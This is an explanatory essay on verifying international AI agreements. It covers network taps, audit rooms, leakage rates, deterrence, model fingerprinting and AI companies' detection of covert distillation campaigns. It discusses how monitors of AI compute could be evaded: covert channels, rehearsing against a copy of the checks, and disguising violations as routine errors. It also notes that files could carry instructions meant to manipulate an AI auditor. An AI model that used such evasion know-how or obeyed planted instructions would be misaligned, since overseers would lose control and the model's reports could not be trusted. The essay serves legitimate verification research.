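3. Computers in the room confirm that the traffic produces the same hashes, and reassemble the official's request and the summary.
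4. They re-run the request on the declared model and compare the results.
5. They check that the model is on the approved list and, if the agreement restricts uses, that the request was lawful.
6. If all the computers agree, the room releases a short result, which may be no more than the list of hashes that passed.

A prover that cannot produce a record with the right hash has failed outright. If the record is genuine but replay gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the computers' results differ from one another, and in that case nothing leaves the room.

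Recording all traffic costs little compared with building the data centre, because text takes up little bandwidth. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates that a unit of 256 chips produces 385,000 tokens per second. Chatbot services often send each token separately, in about 250 bytes of packaging, which comes to 0.77 gigabits per second per unit. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya allows for a hundred times as much traffic and puts the hardware at $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The allowance is large because nobody has published the real mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre.

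The prover's archive would be much bigger than the verifier's. At 600 gigabits per second, it would grow by about 6.5 petabytes a day, though most of that is repetitive packaging that should compress well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that storage would cost a negligible fraction of what a modern data centre costs.

Stock exchanges already record traffic in this way. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 such devices in Frankfurt, and European law requires exchanges to keep time-stamped records. The precedent is relevant because some traders have a motive to hide what they do, but traders, unlike a data centre's operator, do not own the building or employ its guards.

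### Equipment that only one side trusts

The prover would worry that a tap supplied by the verifier leaked secrets, while the verifier would worry that one supplied by the prover skipped some of the traffic. Making a chip that both sides trust is very hard. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip during manufacture without adding any circuitry, a change that would almost certainly go unnoticed even under an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have worked for three decades on electronics that rival states could both trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

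The design avoids the problem by letting each side check the other's equipment. Its main tool is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one continues along both. A splitter contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory.

The verifier supplies the device that computes the hashes, and a splitter on the device's output gives the prover a copy of everything it sends. The prover has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else went out. To stop the device from signalling in subtler ways, the prover's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on at a regular pace. A second splitter, placed after this equipment, lets the verifier confirm that the prover did not alter the hashes.

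The prover could also misuse the parts of network traffic that carry no content, so the gateway rewrites those parts and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. For security reasons, some of the new values have to be random, and whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore generate them together. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match:

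- The verifier reveals 1011.
- The prover reveals 0110.
- The gateway uses 1101.

Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit to its number before seeing the other's. If at least one side chose at random, the result is random.

The audit room applies the same principle to much more complicated machines. It holds at least three small clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. They come from different suppliers and receive identical data, and their outputs must match before anything leaves. Each cluster has a simple, trusted computer that sends the heavy calculation to ordinary AI chips without the prover's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot pass the check by repeating that answer. The check could still fail if all three clusters shared the same flaw.

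Leaks from this room would be more serious than leaks through the tap, because the verifier's programmable machines handle the prover's weights and customers' data. According to Cankaya, even a few leaked bits could matter. A machine that deliberately broke down at a chosen moment would send the verifier one bit, so the two sides would also have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

A cryptographic proof could make the room unnecessary, since none of the verifier's machines would handle the prover's data. Cankaya keeps this as a backup plan. The proof system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, about 30 chips could prove 3,200 passes a day, which is affordable for a large site. But such proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not reproduce the rounding errors of AI chips, so they cannot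 yet confirm an answer bit for bit. Most of them also reveal the model's architecture.

### Digital perimeters and a neutral site

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), had already proposed a similar boundary, which they call a *digital perimeter*. Data cannot cross it without the verifier noticing. They describe four versions:

- The data centre has no outside connection, and couriers carry encrypted files in and out.
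- Network equipment makes commitments to all traffic, much as Cankaya's taps do.
- Gateways encrypt all output with keys from both sides, so neither side can read it alone.
- The gateways encrypt the output and also make commitments to it.

With joint encryption, the prover could not read a file until the verifier agreed to unlock it, whereas a tap only produces evidence for later. But a public service has to deliver readable replies at once, and Harack and colleagues accept that replies to users should not be jointly encrypted. Joint encryption is therefore better suited to holding back a newly trained model than to controlling the answers of a covert model in a data centre that serves the public.

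The two proposals also put the audit in different places. Harack and colleagues would send encrypted records to a data centre in a neutral country or under an international body, where both sides would control access. Each side might also reserve the right to erase the machines, since either could fear that a physical attack on the site would expose its secrets. Cankaya leaves the choice of location open but prefers to put the audit room inside the prover's own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. A state would probably find that easier to accept, but every monitored site would then need its own room, and each room is another place where secrets could leak.

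Harack and colleagues would use *confidential computing*, a feature of recent AI chips that protects data during a calculation and lets an outsider confirm which program ran, but Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust the chips' manufacturers. Harack and colleagues say that someone with physical access might defeat the feature. They also say that the neutral site's security problems have no publicly known solution.

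They also give two warnings that apply to Cankaya's taps. A verifier that can inspect all the data crossing the boundary may still not understand what it means, so a perimeter also needs other checks. And their scheme cannot by itself verify a computation that uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model exchanges data with the outside world while it works. They call this problem potentially unresolvable. The gap is large because AI agents routinely search the web and operate other software. A verifier could replay an agent's steps using the recorded web pages, but it would still have to decide whether each message the agent sent out served the declared task.

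### Stealing a model and using one

At the worst-case leak rate described earlier, 40 megabits per second from 200,000 chips, a prover could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The other leaks the paper considers are far smaller. Exact replay, as in Cankaya's later experiments, could bring the worst-case leak close to zero.

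Cankaya's research note roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second might still leak if all the countermeasures worked. It calls for tests on real traffic, and treats the amount of leakage as the biggest unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough.

A limit on outgoing data that is low enough to prevent theft may not prevent covert use, because an answer can be very short. A 1,000-word report is about 1,300 tokens, or about 22,000 bits at 17 bits per token.

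| Hidden leakage | Time to send a 1-terabyte model | Time to send a 1,000-word report |
|---|---|---|
| 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years | 22 seconds |
| 100 bits per second | About 2,500 years | Under 4 minutes |

Reducing the leak would still restrict what a covert model could do. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1% of the 200,000 chips could support 8,000 agents writing a total of 400,000 tokens per second. That is 6.8 megabits per second, so the worst-case leak could carry all of it. If the leak were limited to 100 bits per second, only about six tokens per second would get out. The agents could not hold thousands of conversations with people outside, but they could still work on a problem for a month and report a flaw in widely used software, or advise for or against a military operation.

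Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden work that ends in a very short message as the main remaining risk, and leave it to compute accounting and other checks. Extra taps between the chips could help by recording the intermediate results of calculations. They would have to sample the traffic, because there is too much to record in full, and would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre. The design also puts no limit on hidden messages coming in, so it would not stop a state from sending questions to its covert model.

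### Deterring a state that must stay hidden

No set of taps would catch everything, and Cankaya argues that it does not need to. The argument draws on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell about adversaries who will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Cheating does not pay if

detection probability × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it could gain from a covert model, any chance of detection above 10% should be enough to deter it. A state that wants to stay in the agreement has to evade every check every time, because one failure exposes it, whereas an openly hostile attacker can fail and try again. This makes several imperfect checks more valuable together than they look separately. If each month of covert use carried an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance of exposure over two years would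 be 71%.

The weak point in that calculation is its assumption of independence. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build a copy of the verification system and rehearse in secret until it found a method that worked reliably. That method might work as well in the 24th month as in the first. Commitments make this less safe for the state, because the verifier can re-examine old records with new software, so the method also has to defeat checks that may be invented years later. Late discovery is a weaker deterrent if the state expects its covert model to bring a decisive advantage within months.

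### When a flag may be a mistake

A mismatch could come from a software bug, a faulty chip or an inspection program that misread an unusual case, but the deterrence argument relies on a flag meaning cheating. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even a low false alarm rate would produce a steady stream of mistaken flags. Investigators would learn to dismiss them, and a cheat could then escape detection even when sampled, as long as its violations looked like the usual errors.

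Checking whether an approved model produced a recorded answer is mechanical. If exact replay fails, all three clusters can repeat the replay, and a fault in one of them will show up as a disagreement. Deciding whether an answer served a forbidden purpose requires judgement, which Cankaya would leave to AI programs called *inspector agents*. In an early demonstration, Hausenloy and Li had Anthropic's Claude read power, memory and temperature data from AI chips and judge whether the chips were training or serving a model, and how large the model was. Another project, Agentic Witnessing, has an AI auditor read private files and return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Its developers warn that text in the files could contain instructions meant to manipulate the auditor. An agreement that limited only which models a state may run would depend much less on AI inspectors than one that also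 restricted how those models were used.

Cankaya proposes that the two sides test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. They would also agree on a series of investigation steps, similar to those of Baker and colleagues, that must end in a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. Negotiators would still have to work out the steps. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

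Agreed steps would make false alarms less likely to cause a serious dispute, but not less frequent. Their frequency depends on how good the inspectors are, and a poor inspector would send more innocent cases to the later, more intrusive steps than anyone could handle. If an honest mistake and a violation left the same records, opening more of those records would not show which had occurred.

Harack and colleagues suggest that, if software cannot resolve a dispute, human assessors examine the disputed records at the neutral site as a last step. For each judgement, they would report only whether the prover had complied. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments inspect source code under tight physical control. But the assessors would remember what they saw, so the prover might insist on strict limits on them afterwards, from a ban on certain jobs to several years of living in isolation.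 Harack and colleagues think the harshest of these limits would be unworkable in most cases.

### What the taps depend on

A tap is useful only if the prover has no other way to communicate with its chips. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter, the taps' cables, everyone who enters and the equipment they touch. Sensors would also detect suspicious radio signals and sound. Cankaya considers keeping leaks below a few kilobits per second much more realistic than eliminating them. That would rule out stealing a large model, but even one kilobit per second could carry the 1,000-word report in 22 seconds. Shielded rooms for secret government work come closer to zero leakage, but their makers assemble and test some of the key parts largely by hand, in small numbers, so it would be hard to supply dozens of large data centres quickly.

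The taps also provide no information about data centres where they aren't installed, so the scheme relies on tracking nearly all AI chips by other means.

Most of the equipment exists only as a design. Its designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, using one inference server and one verification server. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Researchers at Rice University earlier built a gateway that cleans traffic at that speed, but it used a reprogrammed commercial switch and relied on one party being trusted to run it. For a treaty, Cankaya wants the same functions hardwired into a simpler chip, which nobody has yet built.

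Later work has tested parts of the wider system. Cankaya reports that a special networking program can now reproduce traffic bit for bit, which might let a prover regenerate some records instead of storing them. Kimpson's November 2026 measurements of supply current tested a companion check, not the taps. They used sensors from Amodo Design, an engineering company that is also developing taps. Amodo is still investigating whether optical splitters leave a strong enough signal on the fastest links between AI chips.

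## Telling which model produced an answer

A verifier can use power meters, replay and network taps only if the prover grants access. Without it, outsiders can still study the output of a state's AI systems, such as replies from public services, published papers and software. Developers face a smaller version of this problem when they pay for a named model but cannot see which model answers. Their tests are the best available guide to what output can reveal about the model that produced it.

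### Audits of public services

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set comes from a trusted copy of the model, called the *reference*, and the other from the service under audit. Models choose words partly at random, so even two replies from the same model usually differ. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token, and

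distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose that two reference replies of 50 tokens match at 12 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service. If a reply from one set also matches a reply from the other at 12 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only seven, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 7) = 10. To judge whether 10 is large, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. The service fails if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, so an honest service fails 5% of the time.

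With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median probability of 77% of detecting that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked a model. When they swapped models within a set of 13, it detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where the detection rate fell to about 75%. It also detected further training more than half the time, even when they had trained the model only briefly on computer code and tested it on encyclopedia text.

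They then audited 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test's 5% false alarm rate would account for only one or two of those failures. Some of the replies differed more from the reference than a different model's replies would have.

A failed test shows that something differs, but not what. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider, because the serving software differed. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, later tried the test on genuine models under ordinary business settings, such as instructions to act as a customer-support agent, and it wrongly failed them in 29 of 30 trials.

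Fang and colleagues' own method relies on facts that a model has barely learned. They ask the reference model for obscure numbers and keep the questions to which it gives the same answer every time, whether right or wrong. Other models give those answers less often. The auditor counts how often the service's answers differ from the reference model's stored answers and compares this with how often the reference model's own answers differ when it is asked again. The method detected all 155 substitutions in the main test and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services, or on 28 more in September 2026. With no false alarms in 44 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The method flagged seven of 28 real services that resell access to models.

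In all 155 substitutions, the replacement model was in the same price class as the original or a cheaper one. Fang and colleagues left out the 85 pairs in which the replacement came from a more expensive class, because a reseller has no reason to cheat customers by giving them a more expensive model. A state with a covert model would be hiding that kind of substitution. Fang and colleagues report that the method also catches most of these, but they designed and scored it to detect the substitutions a dishonest reseller would make.

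Occasional substitution is harder to catch. In simulations where only some requests went to a substitute model, the method reached a 95% detection probability only when the substitute handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. The covert share in the earlier illustration was much smaller, at one workload in 10,000.

Cheaper tests make more errors. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Models choose poorly at random, and each gives some answers more often than others, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint. Collecting about 326,000 answers cost $34. With the threshold set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, each rate was 7.3%. Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason before answering, including some flagship models, because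 the test relies on immediate answers.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. Some of those failures may be false alarms, because LLMmap, the fingerprinting tool used, rejected 5 of 16 genuine services in trials by Fang and colleagues. A gap in accuracy is stronger evidence. One Google model answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own interface and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that even a fingerprint match with another known model supports a claim about identity but doesn't prove it.

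### What private use withholds

All these tests need a reference for the model that is supposed to be answering, as well as its answers. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) even requires a copy of the reference model on the auditor's own machines.

A state's public chatbot could meet both conditions if the agreement gave the verifier a trusted copy of the declared model. The verifier could then pose as an ordinary user, and if a covert model answered most of the public's questions, one of these tests would probably expose it. But the state would have little reason to use its covert model that way, and would more likely want it for weapons research, military planning or intrusions into foreign networks. Outsiders cannot question a model used for these purposes and seldom see its answers. They also have no copy of it, so they could not recognise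 its style even if a document leaked.

Replay gives the verifier both a reference and the answers, but only for work that the prover has logged.

### Naming a model from its text

An investigator who has only a leaked or published document cannot question the model that wrote it. Several research groups have tried to identify the model from the text alone. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 799 prompts from models in eight families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on features such as length, layout, grammar, word choice and meaning, then tested it on replies to other prompts.

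| Text given to the classifier | Correct family named |
|---|---|
| The original reply | 81% |
| The reply without its opening and closing words, formatting, capitals or punctuation | 67% |
| The reply after another AI model had paraphrased all of it | 72% |
| The paraphrase, stripped in the same way | 56% |
| Guessing at random | 12.5% |

Models clearly have habits that survive a lot of editing. But *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for identifying models, reports that rewriting and changes to a model's settings can weaken these methods. Short texts are also hard to attribute. Given 50 words of stripped paraphrase, Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right only 22% to 27% of the time.

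Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Given a reply from one of two Llama models of the same size but different versions, the classifier identified the correct model 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More text would improve accuracy, and if the classifier's errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 replies from the same source would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But an investigator would need to know that all the replies came from one source, and would need samples from both models to train the classifier.

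An outsider lacks samples of a covert model's output. Modarres and colleagues' classifier can only assign text to one of eight known models, so it would attribute a covert model's text to whichever known model's writing was most similar. Gao and colleagues found that models in the same family write more alike than models of the same size, so the closest match might well be a permitted model from the same developer.

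An investigator could instead check whether a text is consistent with the declared model's output. This needs no sample from the covert model, but a mismatch could also arise because an official rewrote the text or the model was following unusual instructions. A mismatch would be a reason to ask for the records, but I doubt it could support an accusation.

### Models under invented names

AI companies sometimes let the public try an unreleased model under an invented name. Users know there is a model to identify, and they can question it as much as they like. Outsiders would have neither advantage with a covert model, so these cases show roughly how well outsiders can identify a model at best.

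Many of these trials take place on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach models from many companies. On 3 April 2025 it offered a free model called Quasar Alpha. OpenRouter said only, in *“Stealth” model* (2025), that it was an early version from one of the model labs, specialised in coding and could handle a million tokens of text at once. Eleven days later, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that Quasar and a second anonymous model were both tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

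Some users had already guessed the maker from clues unrelated to the quality of the model's reasoning or writing. According to Kilo's *Quasar Alpha*, a blog post by a coding-tool company, the model labelled its calls to other software in OpenAI's format and accepted a message field that only OpenAI and xAI supported at the time.

Style did help identify Pony Alpha, which appeared in February 2026 and turned out to be GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Hugging Face's *GLM-5* reports that the model was given away by its replies, which read like those of earlier GLM models, and by its arrival just when Zhipu had said GLM-5 was due. Some users also connected the name "Pony" with 2026 being the Year of the Horse.

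A model's description of itself is weaker evidence. LexisNexis' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* reports that Hunter Alpha, which appeared in March 2026, described itself in answer to questions from Reuters as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese. Many developers could fit that description, and an operator can train or instruct a model to give any answer about its origin.

The most thorough investigation concerned Ox Alpha, which OpenRouter began to offer on 20 August 2026. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha*, attributed the model to a third party that had chosen to stay anonymous. In *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*, Riley (2026) reports that a developer known as unclecode sent the model nine technical probes and compared its responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four that measured how it split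 text into tokens. No other company's best candidate matched more than two of those four.

Other people studied the same feature and disagreed. Riley mentions one analysis that pointed to OpenAI's method of splitting text. Another analysis, reported by the technology site tbreak, matched the model to Microsoft's and ruled out the leading Chinese developers.

On 26 August, six days after the launch, Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was its own new model, GLM-5.3-Flash. By then, All About Industries reported, Ox Alpha had processed more than 50 trillion tokens. Few investigators will ever have so much output to work with, yet those studying Ox Alpha had not agreed on its maker before the announcement. Z.ai also published the weights, according to SiliconANGLE, which gave everyone a reference copy, but only after the maker was known.

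The probes had found the right company but had matched Ox Alpha to a different model. Unclecode had warned of this in the tool's documentation: “Matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity.” This is a serious limitation for a verifier, which usually already knows which state or company runs a service and needs to know which of that party's models is answering. A covert model could easily have the same interface formats, house style and way of splitting text into tokens as the permitted model beside it.

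Users also misjudged Ox Alpha's ability. Ben Davis, a developer, ran it on ten tasks from a software engineering test and got a score above 80%, against 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6-sol. Davis warned that ten tasks were too few. Chance alone can produce a gap like this, since a model that can solve 60% of such tasks will solve at least eight out of ten about one time in six. On the full set, Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6-sol at a mid-level setting.

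### Finished work

A covert model's most valuable products might be research results or software, which outsiders may eventually see in finished form. Some research papers now disclose AI help, but often without identifying the model. Modarres and colleagues say they used generative AI tools to help write experimental code, find related literature and polish their text, but their statement does not name the tools. Fang and colleagues name the models that formed part of their experiments, but not the AI agents that ran the experiments and wrote the analysis scripts, or the assistants that helped edit the paper. Both statements disclose that AI was involved, but a verifier could not use either to determine which model did the work.

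Even researchers who name the model they used may be wrong about it. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that used unofficial resellers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Researchers who use a reseller can honestly credit their results to a model that never answered their questions. Someone trying to attribute the published work would then repeat the error.

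The work itself probably contains fewer clues than ordinary prose. Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier on prompts left out of its training. It identified the correct model family for 95% of replies that gave advice or argued a case and 88% of creative writing, but only 36% of rewrites of a given text and 39% of replies that combined several sources. They suggest that rewriting and combining sources leave less room for a model's habits to show. A mathematical proof or a repair to existing software leaves even less room in many places, because each step has to follow from the last or fit the surrounding code. Comments, variable names and explanations leave more room, but they are also the easiest parts for a person to rewrite.

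Checking that a result is correct doesn't show which model produced it either. A proof checker accepts a valid proof from any source, and a program that passes its tests may have come from a strong model, a weak one or an experienced programmer.

### Many attempts by a permitted model

Outsiders who cannot recognise a model's style might still infer that an unpermitted model produced a result if it seems too good for any permitted one. That inference is risky because a permitted model may have succeeded after many attempts that outsiders did not see.

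Suppose that a covert model solves a certain problem 60% of the time, and a permitted model solves it only 2% of the time. If the operator can check each answer automatically, it can keep trying until one works:

- The covert model has a 97% chance of at least one success in four attempts (1 − 0.4⁴).
- The permitted model has a 98% chance in 200 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).

The published solution may look the same in both cases, even though one takes 50 times as many attempts. Only the amount of computing differs, and outsiders do not see how much was used.

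A large fleet can make up for a much lower success rate by making more attempts. If the permitted model succeeds once in a million attempts, and each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, a million attempts require 100 billion. The 20,000 chips in the earlier illustration (1% of the prover's fleet) produce 4 million tokens per second and would finish in about seven hours. A single remarkable result is therefore weak evidence of a covert model when the state has millions of chips.

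The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. But a model may lack an idea that the problem requires, and it will then fail in the same way a million times. A specialist working with a permitted model can sometimes supply that idea, and can also reject unpromising drafts and divide a hard problem into parts the model can manage. Several permitted models can also check one another's work. Outsiders who see only the final paper cannot tell whether the decisive step came from a person, a team of ordinary models or one exceptional model.

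A gap in skill between models is more likely to show where repeated attempts don't help, such as in work that nobody can check quickly. An operator that generates 200 plans for a negotiation still has to pick the best one, and it may have no better way to judge them than to use the model that wrote them.

Long tasks can also magnify small differences between models. If a task has 500 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 0.7% of its attempts. A model that gets 99.9% right will finish about 61%. An operator that can test intermediate results and go back to the last good one can close much of this gap, so the gap would be clearest in tasks where mistakes can't be undone, such as an intrusion into a network whose defenders are watching.

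Speed is another possible sign. A model in a live conversation or a contest against a human opponent has no time to make 200 attempts one after another, although a large fleet can make many at once.

A verifier would first have to establish what the permitted models can do when their operator spends heavily on them before using any of these signs. It could run a reference copy on similar tasks, with ample computing and expert help, and compare the results with what the state achieved. That would be expensive, and the comparison would be uncertain for a task done only once. A long series of fast, reliable successes at tasks the reference copy almost always failed would be much harder to explain by luck or extra computing.

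## How AI companies found hidden use in their own traffic

Investigators who try to identify a model from outside see little more than its answers. The company that runs the model also sees who asked, from where, at what time and who paid. In 2026, American AI companies used these records to find hidden use of their own models. They accused Chinese developers of *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers everywhere distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the practice is not illegal in itself. The American companies objected that the Chinese developers had distilled American models covertly, on a huge scale and against the terms of service. The hidden party was a customer rather than an operator, but its requests were mixed into the same kind of lawful traffic that would surround a covert model.

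### Millions of requests among ordinary ones

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its reply. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The developers reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

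Two other companies made similar complaints that month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attempt to copy the reasoning ability of Google's Gemini using over 100,000 prompts. Google attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, without singling out China. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees were getting around its access restrictions and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

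In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including the three from February. It gave totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
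| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot's ten-day operation sent almost 300,000 requests, or about six per account per day, which is as many as an occasional chatbot user might send.

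### What gave the campaigns away

A single request revealed little. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data, a request any honest customer might make. Such requests looked suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations, all exercising the same narrow skill, arrived from hundreds of accounts.

DeepSeek's accounts were also tied together by shared payment methods and identical patterns of traffic sent at coordinated times. Anthropic compared network addresses and the technical details attached to each request. Those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems.

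Links between accounts help show when a pattern is unlikely to be chance. Suppose that 1% of ordinary accounts send a certain kind of repetitive prompt. One account that sends it would not be suspicious. Among 300 accounts that share a payment method, about three would send it by chance, so 150 would need another explanation. That explanation might still be innocent, since the accounts could belong to employees of one firm who use the same software.

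Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for its detection systems, but it can tolerate some mistakes because it can ask a customer it suspects to prove their identity, and close the account if they fail. A verifier that suspects a foreign ministry has no follow-up that is nearly as easy.

### How long detection took

The companies have not published start and detection dates together, so detection delays are known only roughly. Google recognised the campaign in its traffic in real time. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But the campaign had made 13 million exchanges by the time it ended. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

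Alibaba's case shows how incomplete an early discovery can be. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic told two US senators about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic had identified the campaign within 50 days of the first exchange it counted. It later reported a total of 151 million exchanges for May to July. If both figures count the same activity, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, an average of about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic found it, or the first count missed a large part of it.

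Bans did not end the campaign. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. OpenAI began raising similar concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and a year later it was still finding new methods of concealment, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

A verifier could benefit from finding hidden use even without stopping it, because proof of one violation could trigger a penalty. The penalties in these cases were weak. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all reappear in Anthropic's September account, seven months after Anthropic first named them, so exposure alone evidently did not deter them.

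### Claude under another company's name

Two of the campaigns closely resemble the substitution a verifier would fear. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in the ten-day operation and shown customers the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected users of coding tools. The people affected included an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company and someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. Both sent confidential material that they would presumably have kept from an American company.

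These customers saw the answers, but Anthropic's records exposed the substitution. Moonshot's servers must also have handled every forwarded request, but Moonshot did not want to publicise this. The discovery depended on a second company that had a copy of the traffic and an interest in disclosing it. A state that ran its own covert model on its own chips would have no outside supplier with records that could expose it.

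### The accusations and the replies

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI developers. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They advise companies to look for usage out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. They also urge AI developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare records, because each campaign was spread across many services and no single company could see all of it.

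Most of the accused companies did not reply in public, but the Chinese government did. The three companies named in February had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry said the US advisory had no factual or legal basis, called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to the country's own technological strength.

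Chinese officials were somewhat less absolute in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, cites a US official who said that in talks in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers describe using OpenAI's models to generate training material for Alibaba's Qwen models. Such papers are good evidence of distillation, but they do not confirm the fraudulent accounts or Anthropic's totals. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and the company competes with those it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China.

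The evidence is weaker on what the developers did with the answers. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that researchers doubted this because Fable 5 had been public only since 1 July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* dates K3's release to 16 July. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in a September advisory, but Anthropic's report that month mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt that Zhipu abandoned. The advisory also says DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but that model came out in September 2025, so a government can get such details wrong even with access to companies' records.

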